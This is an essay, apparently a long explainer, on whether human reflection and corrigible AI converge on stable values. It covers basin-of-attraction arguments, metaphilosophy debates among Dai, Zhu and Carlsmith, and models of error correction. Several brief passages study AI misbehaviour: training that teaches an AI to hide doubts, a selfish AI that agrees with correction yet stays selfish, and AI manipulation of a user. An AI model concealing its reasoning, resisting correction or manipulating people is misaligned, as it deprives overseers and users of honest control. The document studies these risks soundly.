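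In a longer comment, one writer argues that people and a corrigible AI could take a series of steps, each of which seems reasonable and cautious to the people living at the time, and still reach one of several stable outcomes. The AI shapes the society in which people grow up, those people correct the AI, and fashions change as they always have. The writer would find it "pretty astonishing" if only one stable path existed over several generations. Every stable outcome would look good to the people in it, since otherwise they would ask the AI to change course.

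Approval at each step is therefore a weak safeguard. The commenter imagines future people who spend their lives with electrodes stimulating the pleasure centers of their brains and have no complaints. To tell them apart from wiser descendants whose choices merely look strange to us, he proposes asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. The test rules out the electrodes, but it is a value judgment from outside the process, and someone who thought only pleasure mattered would reject it.

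### Dearnaley's argument that an AI would correct itself

Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, argues that a capable AI with roughly the right goals would work out for itself that it should improve them. It would need to accept four propositions:

- Fallible people built it, so its goals may contain mistakes.
- Those people would want its goals to match theirs.
- Matching them is the correct design, so any mismatch is a fault to repair.
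- If its wishes conflict with theirs, it should do what they want.

An AI that accepted Dearnaley's propositions would study human values and adjust its goals to fit them. Dearnaley notes that he needed only 231 words to state the propositions and concludes that designers would have to make serious mistakes to miss the basin.

Any capable AI will know the first two, which are facts about its history and its makers. The third is harder to defend. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), Dearnaley sets out the argument in 23 steps and bases it on a definition of purpose. Under this definition, evolution gives living things the purpose of passing on their genes, and makers give artifacts theirs. A commenter objects that this confuses the reason someone made a thing with the goal the thing pursues. An AI could agree that it fails its makers' purpose and not care. People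 often do the same. A woman who chooses to have no children fails her purpose by Dearnaley's definition, but learning this gives her no reason to change her mind.

The fourth proposition nearly assumes the conclusion, because an AI that puts people's wishes first whenever they conflict with its own is already corrigible in the way that matters most. The remaining claim, that such an AI would correct its other mistakes, is roughly Christiano's.

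Dearnaley also considers the objection that an AI will judge any proposed new goals by its present ones and so reject them. He replies that this verdict is so predictable that it carries no information, so a smart AI would ignore it and ask which goals are closer to what its makers wanted. But a predictable answer can still be the right one to act on. Marta would predictably refuse a pill that made her enjoy hurting dogs, and few people would call her refusal an error of reasoning.

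Dearnaley concedes that selfishness could defeat the process. A slightly selfish AI might accept that its selfishness is a defect and let people remove it, whereas a very selfish one would agree with the argument but carry on being selfish. An unstable balance point, like x = 0 in the equation dx/dt = x − x³, lies somewhere between them and forms part of the basin's border. He thinks that training a language model on human writing and doing nothing more would very likely produce an AI outside the basin.

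In his earlier post, he judged that GPT-4 was already inside the basin, because it answered questions about alignment well. In the later post, he thought it was close but perhaps not quite inside. Such answers show what a model knows about human wishes, but as another commenter pointed out, a model can know what people want without wanting the same thing.

The case for a basin is stronger for an AI built from the start as a value learner, meaning that it aims to act on human values, recognizes that it doesn't fully know them, and learns about them from evidence. Such an AI soon corrects a bad first guess. Suppose Marta cares about animal welfare, but the AI starts out thinking there is only a 1% chance that she does and a 99% chance that she cares only about price. Each time she pays extra for a welfare label, the odds that she cares about animal welfare double, because she is twice as likely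 to do this if she cares about it as if she cares only about price. After ten such purchases, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favor.

This has two limits. If the AI gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise that probability. And if the AI misunderstands how choices reflect values, for instance by treating every hurried purchase as carefully considered, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong answer.

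### Three claims that share a word

The three claims differ in what moves, what it is supposed to approach and what does the correcting:

| Claim | What changes | What it approaches | What corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | How far the AI accepts and assists correction | Full corrigibility | The overseer, with the AI's help |
| Learning | The AI's estimate of someone's values | The values that person has | Evidence about her choices and opinions |
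| Reflection | The person's own values | Values that more reflection would leave unchanged | Arguments and experience, judged by her current standards |

When an AI tries to learn Marta's values, it has something to match, because those values exist independently of its estimate. When Marta reflects, she is revising the values themselves, and unless there are moral facts that she can detect, she has only her own standards to check her revisions against.

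An AI can learn a person's values even when a small change in her starting values would lead her to a different endpoint. Suppose Marta's values, x, change at the rate x − x³, so they have endpoints at +1 and −1, and at each step the AI closes half the gap between its estimate and her current values. The AI's estimate starts at 0.4. If Marta starts at +0.01, both approach +1, and if she starts at −0.01, both approach −1. The AI learns equally well in both cases, so we can't infer from its success how many endpoints she has.

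The AI may also influence Marta. If its advice first moves her a tenth of the way towards its mistaken estimate of her values, she goes from −0.01 to +0.031, which is across the border, and then approaches +1. The AI's estimate ends up matching her values, and comparing the two would not reveal that the AI's early error determined what those values became.

Christiano's argument doesn't apply to human reflection, because it depends on an overseer who stays in place while the AI improves. Dearnaley's doesn't either, because people have no designer whose wishes could settle what they ought to value. The idea that may still apply is that someone who knows she is fallible will want to find her mistakes. Marta can want this too, but she has to recognize a mistake by her present standards. Whether skill at philosophy would let her correct those standards is a separate question.

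Gillen's objection is easier to apply to Marta. She can correct only the faults she notices, so her values may stop changing while they still have faults that would appear only in a situation she has never faced.

Deference can work against reflection. A commenter on Gillen's post describes a Christian who takes every doubt to his pastor, who talks him out of it. This reliably keeps him in line with the pastor, but if Christianity is false, as the commenter believes, it also prevents him from ever finding out.

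People can also accept one claim and reject another. Soares reportedly denies that there is a basin around corrigibility, but he told a commenter on Dai's post that he believes moral deliberation converges across different ways of doing it. Both reports are second-hand, and the commenter never learned his reasons. The two beliefs are consistent, because whether human reflection has a single endpoint is a separate question from whether AIs tend to resist correction.

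Another of Dai's commenters proposes studying human reflection directly. Researchers would survey people's views in detail, group them by those views, send them on a retreat for moral reflection, and check whether the initial groups predict people's final views. If they do, that would suggest several basins, or that the retreat was too short for differences to fade. The commenter notes that testing whether one person would reach the same endpoint twice is harder, because it would require copies of that person.

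## Whether skill at philosophy makes reflection correct itself

If Marta became better at philosophy, she might recognize more of her own mistakes, and it would matter less which argument about meat she happened to hear first. Some writers on AI go further and claim that reflection converges only if the reasoner can tell good reasoning from bad, including in her own thinking.

The thesis is too strong if taken literally. Someone who never changes her mind has a stable endpoint, and a village that listens to a single preacher may agree about everything, but neither case shows that anyone corrected a mistake. The thesis is more plausible for people who start from different views and hear different arguments. If they end up agreeing, and not by luck, it is probably because each of them found and corrected her mistakes.

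### Doing philosophy well and knowing how to do it

When Marta notices that the argument from existence would also justify breeding people for their organs, she shows philosophical competence. Metaphilosophical competence is the ability to judge how to reason about such questions. She would need it to decide whether one repellent consequence is enough reason to reject a principle, or to notice that she usually accepts the first argument she hears.

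The two terms come from a 2018 exchange between Wei Dai and Alex Zhu, who was writing about AI alignment. Zhu had used "metaphilosophical competence" for a mixture of rationality and skill at philosophy. Dai found this confusing and wanted to reserve the term for the ability to reason about what philosophy is and how to do it, or how to teach it to an AI. Zhu replied that these abilities aren't sharply distinct, so anyone with enough of one has enough of all. In Zhu's view, a good enough philosopher would work out how to do philosophy, since that is a philosophical question, and would also work out what it is to act rationally and then act that way.

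Dai found this plausible but was not convinced by the arguments. Someone could discover a procedure for doing philosophy but be too slow to carry it out, or work out what rationality requires but not be moved by it. He imagined a simple robot, built to get rid of blue things, with a philosophy module connected only to its loudspeaker. The robot could broadcast a flawless critique of its own behavior and go on behaving the same way.

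People can have this problem too. Marta could write a good essay on how first arguments bias people and still trust the first argument she encounters. The philosophers who showed order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study may also have been able to explain the bias that affected them.

### Zhu's argument about power

Zhu imagines a button that makes one person a quadrillion times more powerful, with faster thought, more intelligence and enough resources to overpower everyone else. Zhu would be uneasy about pressing it for anyone, even though whoever was chosen would have a human genome and upbringing and would almost certainly care about the future of humanity. The person might fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that takes an enormous or infinite time to abandon. Or she might do something irreversible before she learned better, such as committing genocide or building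 a superintelligence without appreciating the risks.

He concludes that having human values is not enough for alignment. A powerful agent must also be able to discover that it is wrong before it makes the mistake permanent. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would face the same problem with any more powerful successor it built.

One commenter suggested treating bad values and bad reasoning as separate problems, since more thinking might fix only the second. Zhu answered that values often come from reasoning. For example, a man might act selfishly because he thinks everyone is selfish, and other people might respond in kind, which would confirm his opinion. If he understood this loop, he might try being generous, find that people were generous back, and stop being selfish. More intelligence would not guarantee that he noticed the loop, especially if he believed his values were fixed.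 Zhu's answer fits the selfish man, but the commenter pointed out that an AI's desire for paperclips might not rest on any mistake, in which case even perfect reasoning would not change its values.

Zhu guessed, without much confidence, that fewer than 100 living people, and perhaps none, would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe if the button were pressed for them. A commenter thought more than 1% of humanity would, because that many would use the power to let the world go on deliberating much as it does now, perhaps after preventing nuclear war. I find the commenter's guess more plausible, because handing a question back to everyone else takes modesty more than philosophical skill. It also fits Zhu's own claim that humanity has avoided any obvious permanent pit because no single ideology has dominated the world. If so, much of the error correction happens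 between people rather than within one person.

### A balance between old errors and new ones

Some arithmetic shows how much correction reflection needs. Suppose each step removes a fraction c of the errors Marta has and adds e new ones. If she has Eₙ errors after n steps, then

Eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)Eₙ + e

The number of errors stops changing when the errors removed, cE, equal the errors added, e, which happens at E = e/c. With c = 0.2 and e = 1, that is 5 errors. If she starts with 50, she has 41 after one step, 33.8 after two, about 10 after ten and about 5.5 after twenty. If she starts with none, the number rises towards 5. If c falls to 0.01, the number settles at 100 instead, and if c falls to zero, she gains one error per step without limit.

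This is partly encouraging, because a reasoner who catches only a fifth of her errors at each step still recovers from a very bad start. But she never gets rid of all her errors, and two people with five errors each may be wrong about different things, one about animals, say, and the other about promises.

Skill can also lead to more new errors, since a more skilled person thinks of more arguments and so has more ways to go wrong. If practice doubles c to 0.4 but triples e to 3, Marta settles at 7.5 errors, more than before.

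Marta may also be unable to detect some errors at all. Suppose one new error in ten is undetectable. The number of detectable errors settles at 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, while the undetectable ones accumulate at 0.1 per step, reaching 10 after a hundred steps and 100 after a thousand. Marta would see only the detectable errors, so by her own count she would have almost finished reflecting when most of her errors were still to come.

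### When the faculty that finds errors is faulty

The calculation so far keeps c constant, but an error about method can lower c. If Marta decides that doubt is a sign of weak character, she will catch fewer of her other mistakes. Suppose c = 0.2 × (1 − E/25), so that her ability to find errors declines as they accumulate and reaches zero at 25. She now removes errors as fast as she makes them at two levels, about 6.9 and 18.1. If she starts with 18 errors, she slowly recovers to about 7, but if she starts with 19, she gets worse forever.

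So whether a person is self-correcting can depend on where she starts, and Zhu and his critic were in effect disagreeing about whether most people are self-correcting. Nobody has measured c or e for a real person, and how anyone could is not obvious, because counting errors requires a standard for what counts as an error.

Better self-correction can make two reasoners diverge faster if they use different standards. Suppose two versions of Marta start at 0 on a line of possible views. One thinks the correct view is +1, the other thinks it is −1, and at each step each of them closes a fraction c of the remaining distance to the view she thinks is correct. After five steps, they are 1.34 apart if c = 0.2 and 1.94 apart if c = 0.5. In the second case, each has almost no errors left by her own standards.

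A commenter on Zhu's argument looked for a neutral test of who is mistaken, using the example of an angry teenager who wants to kill everyone. If he wants this only because he believes the moon is made of green cheese, we can use the facts to show that he is wrong. If his wish doesn't depend on a factual belief like that, we could ask whether an argument would change his mind, but a good enough persuader can talk some people into anything. We could also ask whether he would regret it later, but someone who turned himself into a paperclip maximizer would have no regrets, even though the person he would otherwise have been would be horrified. The commenter concluded that we don't understand what a philosophical mistake is well enough to say whether someone is making one.

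Others raised the same difficulty about whole societies. Someone who argued against slavery in 1600 could expect people to dismiss the argument. Even if he had proved that later generations would agree with him, people might have taken that future agreement as a sign of moral decline. It is hard to argue people out of a view they have settled into, whether it is mistaken or correct.

### Dai on the missing account of method

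Dai thinks that nobody has an adequate account of how to do philosophy, and that this should worry anyone who plans to rely on reflection. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can go back and edit its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it leaves the right answer standing after finitely many edits, but an observer can't tell whether the latest edit was the last. Mathematicians can settle a dispute by producing a proof, but there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument that would settle every dispute in philosophy.

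He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that affects how a person does both in future. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments by imitating people, but it has few examples of people proposing arguments to learn from, and it can't observe the hidden state. The effects of hearing one argument before another would be part of that state. An AI could therefore rate every argument exactly as Marta does and still end up with different values, because it would think of different arguments next.

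The philosopher Timothy Williamson is more optimistic about the discipline. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (Nardo, 2026) summarizes his position that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of people. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences can do philosophy too, and whatever corrects errors in those sciences should also work in philosophy. Nardo thinks Dai is more likely to be right. In the discussion of the paper, the main objection was that we have imperfect formal accounts of ideal reasoning in science and mathematics, but nothing remotely similar for philosophy. Another commenter remarked that philosophers easily get stuck in wrong answers because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and they get no corrective feedback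 from reality.

I find the point about reality stronger than the one about formal accounts. Scientists corrected one another's mistakes for centuries before anyone had a formal theory of induction, but they could test their claims with experiments.

A critic of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) doubts that philosophy has a correct method. On this view, people may just reason as their history and surroundings have taught them to, and there is no right way of doing philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. The critic also thinks that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and would learn more by building institutions and seeing what fails. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way, but he accepted that there might be no correct method and wished that more people were studying the possibility. If there is no correct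 method, "the fraction of errors removed" has no shared meaning, and reasoners with different methods have no common level to settle at.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics.

### Whether alignment training gets in the way

Dai had hoped for AIs that were both aligned with people and very good at philosophy. In December 2025 he argued that the two aims may conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent reasoner should be unsure what they are. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might have to follow them even where people want something else. If a person's real values are the ones she would reach on reflection, the same holds for the AI, and its real values may not match any person's. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously can't be certain that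 it ought to serve people.

Training that rewards such certainty could therefore teach the AI to avoid the reasoning that leads to doubt. The AI might come to deny that there are any moral truths, say that it is uncertain about ethics but never apply this to its own values, or learn to hide its doubts. In the calculation, such training would set c to zero for one important class of errors. Dai was unsure how much weight to give the argument.

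One commenter suggested dividing the work between a non-agent system that does philosophy and agents that only follow instructions. Another replied that doubt about the nature of values needn't become doubt about which values to hold. This seems right, since someone can be unsure whether moral facts exist and still be quite sure that they shouldn't torture a dog. This distinction weakens Dai's claim that a competent AI would have to hesitate, but it doesn't show that training would preserve it, because a process that punishes expressions of doubt may well suppress both kinds.

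In other comments Dai warns that AIs may be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because training works best with plenty of data or with feedback that is fast and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. AIs might even slow philosophy down by producing bad arguments that people find convincing. He also doubts that more arguments would bring agreement, because the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, and philosophers who have read the same part of it still disagree about what follows. But he also notes that philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments, so AI could speed it up more than it speeds up science.

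### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn a word like "honest" from everyday situations, but an AI will face situations where ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the word applies. It then needs to extend the concept in a way people would endorse on reflection.

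He calls this "human-like" philosophy rather than "good" or "correct" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct extension. For example, people with different values will disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but so may people who share the same values and refine them differently. We may want an AI to refine them our way simply because it is ours, even if we can't describe it. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it science.

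Carlsmith accepts that if the method depends on accidents of human psychology, other accidents may lead different humans to different methods, even on reflection. This raises the question "Whose version of philosophy?", which is like "aligned to whom?", and he doesn't try to answer it. His position therefore neither supports convergence between people nor depends on it.

He needs people to "take the next few steps well", without knowing the whole path or where it leads. He thinks this has always been our situation. People often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and still carry on. A mistake is an existential matter only if it puts us on the wrong path more or less permanently.

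His main example of a mistake that might do so is manipulation. An AI that can predict how Marta will react to every possible wording can't always avoid manipulating her by asking what she would count as manipulation. If her answer depends on the wording, the AI determines her answer by choosing how to ask. It then has to work out for itself what counts as manipulation in new cases, and if it does so badly, it may also damage her ability to notice the mistake.

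Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, since a superintelligence would know how people reason, but he thinks the disposition is harder to achieve. The problem with Dai's robot with the loudspeaker is also one of disposition.

### Where Carlsmith and Dai disagree

Carlsmith and Dai both think that philosophy matters for AI and that human methods may not lead everyone to the same answer. They disagree about how safe it is to proceed without understanding those methods better. Carlsmith wants to train AIs on good examples of philosophical reasoning, use AIs to help people evaluate work they could not have produced, and study how AIs reflect when given the chance. In a January 2026 reply to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubted that this would be enough, since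 human feedback is slow and expensive and has no ultimate standard behind it, and human judgment may fail when a much more capable system optimizes for its approval.

He also worried that if AIs overtake people in most fields while the AIs' philosophy is still poor or distorted, it may be too late to stop and fix it. He later saw a slim chance of avoiding this. AIs that are bad at philosophy might still have the metaphilosophical competence to recognize this weakness and see why it is dangerous.

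His last objection is that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition. Designers would then have to impose their own tradition on everyone, copy the whole range of traditions with its errors, or find some compromise. Carlsmith could reply that disagreement doesn't imply error where there is no correct answer, but the designers would still have to choose.

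In the error calculation, Carlsmith's plan works if c stays above zero while AI transforms the world. Dai fears that AI will lower c and also raise e by flooding people with persuasive arguments. I think Carlsmith is right that nobody has ever known the endpoint in advance and that this alone is no reason for despair. But the mistakes people survived in the past were mostly ones that somebody else was free to point out, and his own example of manipulation shows how people could lose that freedom.

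### Telling agreement from confidence

Reasoners who become more competent should move closer together if competence corrects errors, but if it only makes each person's views more coherent, they should become more confident without changing their positions. Suppose Marta's two versions begin 70% confident in opposite answers to a factual yes-or-no question, and after years of study each is 95% confident in its original answer. Both have become more confident, but exactly one of them is right, as before.

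In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes looking for convergence among separately trained AIs. Human philosophers would grade the first generation of AIs, which would grade the next, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. If graders rewarded agreement with themselves, the AIs would converge whether or not they were getting better at philosophy. The blogger would trust the AIs where they converged, but admits that the process could lead in several directions, since an ideal Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian.

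The same essay describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman for measuring competence more independently. Developers would train AIs to reason by different rules, some relying more on intuitions and others more on simplicity. They would test which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the AIs using those rules the philosophical questions. This could show that a reasoner isn't careless in general, but not that the best rules for forecasting are also the best for ethics, where, as Carlsmith observes, nobody ever gets empirical feedback and a consensus can be wrong.

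Agreement among reasoners is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time, so the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 69 to 1. If all five copied their opinion from the same source, the odds are only 7 to 3. AIs that learned from much the same human writing may be closer to the second case. When a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested checking models of philosophy against each other and against human reasoners, Dai objected that they could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

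A better experiment would start with reasoners who hold opposed views and have learned from different material. The experimenters would measure skill independently of conclusions, for example by planting a fault in each reasoner's method and seeing whether the reasoner finds it. They would record how far apart the reasoners' views are separately from how confident they are, and include kinds of questions that nobody used in training. Skill is bringing agreement if the reasoners who find more faults also end up closer together, whatever order they meet the arguments in, but not if they end up just as far apart and more certain. Surveys that compare trained philosophers with other people test something similar, but much less cleanly, because training also teaches people what other philosophers believe.

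## Whether reflection comes to an end

A simple argument suggests that Marta's reflection must stop eventually, whether or not she is good at philosophy. Suppose she could hold only finitely many views, N in all, and scores them by a fixed standard, such as how well they fit her judgments about cases. Suppose also that she changes her view only when the new one scores strictly higher. Then she can change it at most N − 1 times:

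1. The score rises with every change, so she never returns to a view she has left.
2. There are only N views, so she runs out of new ones after at most N − 1 changes.

The limit on the number of changes may be too high to matter. A hundred yes-or-no questions allow about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, and at one change per second Marta could take 40 billion trillion years to work through them. A coarser score lowers the limit. If Marta scores her views only by how many contradictions they contain, and each change must reduce that number, then starting with 20 contradictions she can change her view at most 20 times.

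The proof also doesn't show where Marta stops. She may get stuck at a view that is better than any she could move to directly, even though she could reach a still better one by passing through worse ones. Newman's lemma shows that each starting point has only one endpoint if reflection is certain to stop and if, whenever Marta could change her view in two different ways, further changes could bring the two results back together. The order in which she hears the arguments then makes no difference to where she ends up, though someone who starts from other views may still end up elsewhere.

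### When the assumptions fail

New arguments and concepts keep adding to the list of possible views. Marta can't have an opinion about animal rights until she has the idea of a right, and learning it may change her views again after they had settled. Whether they ever settle for good depends on how quickly the effect of new arguments shrinks. If the nth argument moves her view by 1/2ⁿ, always in the same direction, the total shift is at most 1. If the nth argument moves it by 1/n instead, the total is about 7.5 after a thousand arguments and 14.4 after a million. That total grows without limit, so her view keeps drifting even though each argument moves it less than the one before.

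Marta may also revise the standards she uses to score views. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. If she could switch freely, she would go back and forth forever. Marta could alternate between principles in the same way if holding a simple one made her care more about awkward cases and holding a complicated one made her want simplicity. If there are finitely many combinations of view and standard, and she moves between them by a fixed rule, she must eventually repeat one, so she either stops or cycles. If there are infinitely many standards, she can drift without ever repeating a combination. Each view might also bring with it the standards by which it looks best, in which case every view is an endpoint.

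Ties are less of a problem. If Marta changes her view only for a strict improvement, she keeps her present view when another ties with it. But two improvements may tie with each other, and if she chooses between them by coin toss, the result may determine which of several endpoints she reaches. If she also moves between equally good views, she may keep switching among them indefinitely.

Comparisons can also run in a circle. Suppose Marta is choosing between giving up meat, buying it only from good farms, and buying cheap meat while making a modest donation to an animal welfare campaign. She ranks these policies by three considerations and prefers whichever policy wins on two of them:

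| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total help to animals | Donation | Good farms | No meat |
| Lives of the animals she pays for | Good farms | No meat | Donation |
| Cost | No meat | Donation | Good farms |

Marta prefers good farms to giving up meat, the donation to good farms, and giving up meat to the donation. This is Condorcet's paradox, familiar from elections. No fixed score could produce these preferences, because giving up meat would have to score higher than itself. Marta therefore keeps cycling through the three policies. She can force herself to stop by never returning to a policy she has rejected, but where she stops then depends on where she began. If she starts with giving up meat, she ends with the donation. If she starts with good farms, she ends with giving up meat, and if she starts with the donation, she ends with good farms.

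### Choosing how to reflect

Marta might try to avoid these problems by adopting a better procedure for reflecting, but she would have to choose one. In a 2021 essay on the view that a person's idealized values determine what is good for her, Carlsmith argues that different ways of idealizing the same person could produce very different selves. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny machines, computing something that no present human could understand. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. He asks if anything could settle whether the imagined Carlsmith has seen something precious or gone wrong.

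He looks at three possible grounds for calling one process the right one:

- Something independent of the person's attitudes, such as full information. But the facts don't tell her how much weight to give simplicity against intuition, and the order in which she learns them may affect her conclusions.
- Her present attitudes. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and the procedure she would set up might depend on the weather, her breakfast or the books she happened to read first.
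- The attitudes she would have after idealization. This is circular, and it is too easy for a process to win its own approval. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing.

More checking doesn't produce a natural stopping point either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thought. He then asks why not have a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks, and compares these additions to a game of naming the largest number.

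Carlsmith allows that all these procedures might converge in the limit. Replying to a commenter who raised the question, he called it empirical but guessed that individual deliberators would show "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions".

Carlsmith concludes that a person must at some point decide what to value, even if every procedure leads to the same place, because there may be nothing further to discover. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self and the process that created it. Someone who believes reflection has an endpoint could answer that this rejection is itself a step of reflection, so a process that left it out had not finished.

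*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) also ends with a choice between ideal selves. In one example, a woman called Greenie wants good relationships and interesting experiences, but most of all she wants to protect the environment. Idealization could make her a marine biologist or an eco-terrorist. Both would be consistent and fully informed, and each would be appalled by the other. Favoring the ideal self closest to the present Greenie requires a measure of closeness, and Horne finds no neutral one. Doing so also favors the values that idealization was supposed to correct. Letting the ideal selves vote may end in deadlock or in Condorcet's paradox. Horne therefore leaves the actual Greenie free to choose which ideal self has authority over her.

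One of Carlsmith's commenters suggested that idealizing is only an interim view of ethics, to use until someone discovers what morality really is. People might once have defined mathematical truth as whatever they would believe after ideal reflection, but they now have more direct accounts. Carlsmith had once held a similar position. He thought that if there are moral facts, idealizing is our best chance of finding them, and if there are none, it determines what we should value. He gave this up partly because he came to doubt that "do your idealization procedure" picks out anything definite. The commenter still thought that the lack of a better theory is only weak evidence that none exists, since people may not have been clever enough to find one. If the commenter is right, diverging endpoints would show that some reasoners are mistaken, but Marta still couldn't tell which of her endpoints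 was the mistake.

Another commenter defended a gradual form of idealization. People could first remove the most obvious obstacles to good thinking, such as the threat of extinction, and then let their better-placed selves choose the next improvement. The commenter expected this method to lose most of its value after a few steps, when only the hard questions remained.

### Whether one person could take in every life

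Reflection would have a clear end if someone could know everything that bears on her choice, since no new information could then change her mind. Richard Brandt's theory of a person's good and Railton's ideal advisor theory both rely on such a fully informed person. Railton's theory uses the advice she would give her actual self rather than her wishes for herself. Shemmer (2011) explains why in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. A laborer's informed self might have learned to love proving theorems, but that would give the laborer no reason to attempt one.

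Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument from two premises: a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can change how she experiences the next. Suppose Marta's adviser tries out life as a farmer and then as a nun. If she remembers the farm, she doesn't experience the convent as someone who has always lived there would. If she forgets each life and recovers all the memories at the end, she has to judge the lives from some final perspective, which may distort what each was like.

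Sobel still saw a point in being better informed. The philosopher David Enoch had objected that if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them. We have reason to repair a watch, he argued, only because there is a correct time for it to show. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information shows a person what her options are really like. For example, someone who wants to know her favorite ice cream will clean her palate between samples and vary their order.

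Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the life a person leads may shape her feelings, whereas eating licorice ice cream doesn't give her new tastes. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the paper, a life of sympathetic attention to others develops feelings that a life of determined obtuseness would stifle. On Rosati's argument, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

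Hearing one argument can change how a person judges the next, much as living one life would change how they experienced another. After Marta accepted the argument from pain, the argument from existence sounded like an excuse to her. Even a being who had heard every argument would have heard them in some order, and that order could affect its conclusions unless it could consider each argument unaffected by the rest.

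Other replies don't rely on a single vantage point. crazy88, writing on LessWrong with a co-author, suggests simulating many versions of a person, developed from different times and along different paths, and having some of them vote and trade as a parliament. No member would need to have lived every life, but the result might depend on which versions were chosen as members. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and that a fallible one might be good enough. He also describes a proposal by Stephen Campbell to compare lives in pairs and award points for each win. In a circle like Marta's, though, every option wins once and loses once, so all three tie.

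The most recent defense, Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), defends partly informed preferences as a standard and rejects fully informed ones. The amount of information required varies from choice to choice. On this approach, Marta needs to know enough for the decision in front of her and can leave open whether she would ever reach a final view.

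### Guidance without an endpoint

Marta can get some guidance from reflection even if it never ends, provided that some of her judgments stop changing. Suppose she also considers a fourth policy, buying the cheapest meat and donating nothing, which she judges worse than each of the three she cycles among. However long she cycles, she has a settled reason not to choose it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his idealized selves. They may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them will want to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats.

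It is harder to know which judgments have settled for good. Suppose each of Marta's judgments has a 1% chance of changing at every step. About 37% of them survive 100 steps, but fewer than 1% survive 500. Now suppose the chance falls with each step, and is 1/(n + 1)² at step n. About half of her judgments survive 100 steps, and nearly all of those never change. So a judgment that has lasted for years is much more likely to be permanent if her changes of mind have been getting rarer.

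Some people would argue that Marta should bet on convergence anyway. If her reflection has a single endpoint, she loses by keeping her present convictions, and if it has none, all outcomes are equally good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay rejects this argument for people who already have firm convictions, because without convergence they might give up something they think worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of some procedure. The bet makes more sense on questions where Marta has no strong view, so she could reasonably defer to further reflection about wild animals but not about whether cruelty is wrong.

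### Stopping and merely pausing

If Marta hasn't changed her mind for a year, she may have reached an endpoint, or she may be bored, entrenched or out of ideas. Boredom should pass when she has rested or faces a decision that matters to her. If she is out of ideas, she may start changing her mind again when she talks to someone who has read different books.

Entrenchment is harder to detect, because an entrenched person may listen to every argument and find a fault in each. An experimenter could test for it by giving her arguments with the same structure as the ones she rejects, but on a subject she doesn't care about, and seeing whether she accepts them. Carlsmith notes that some people might even endorse procedures that keep their views stable by fixing their beliefs early and leaving them permanently ignorant.

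No test can establish that Marta has reached a final equilibrium, because her views would have to survive every argument, even one that first changed her standards. Suppose she hears 100 arguments, drawn at random from a large collection, and none of them changes her mind. If 3% of the collection could change her mind, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But in a collection of 10,000, almost 300 arguments could still change her mind. The collection also can't include arguments that nobody has thought of yet.

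## The argument from convergence in science

Like people reflecting on their values, scientists can't prove that they have reached a final view, since a future experiment could overturn it. Yet people who measure the same physical quantity in different ways usually get the same number. Some philosophers see this as a reason to expect that moral reflection would also converge if people carried it far enough.

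### Peirce and the speed of light

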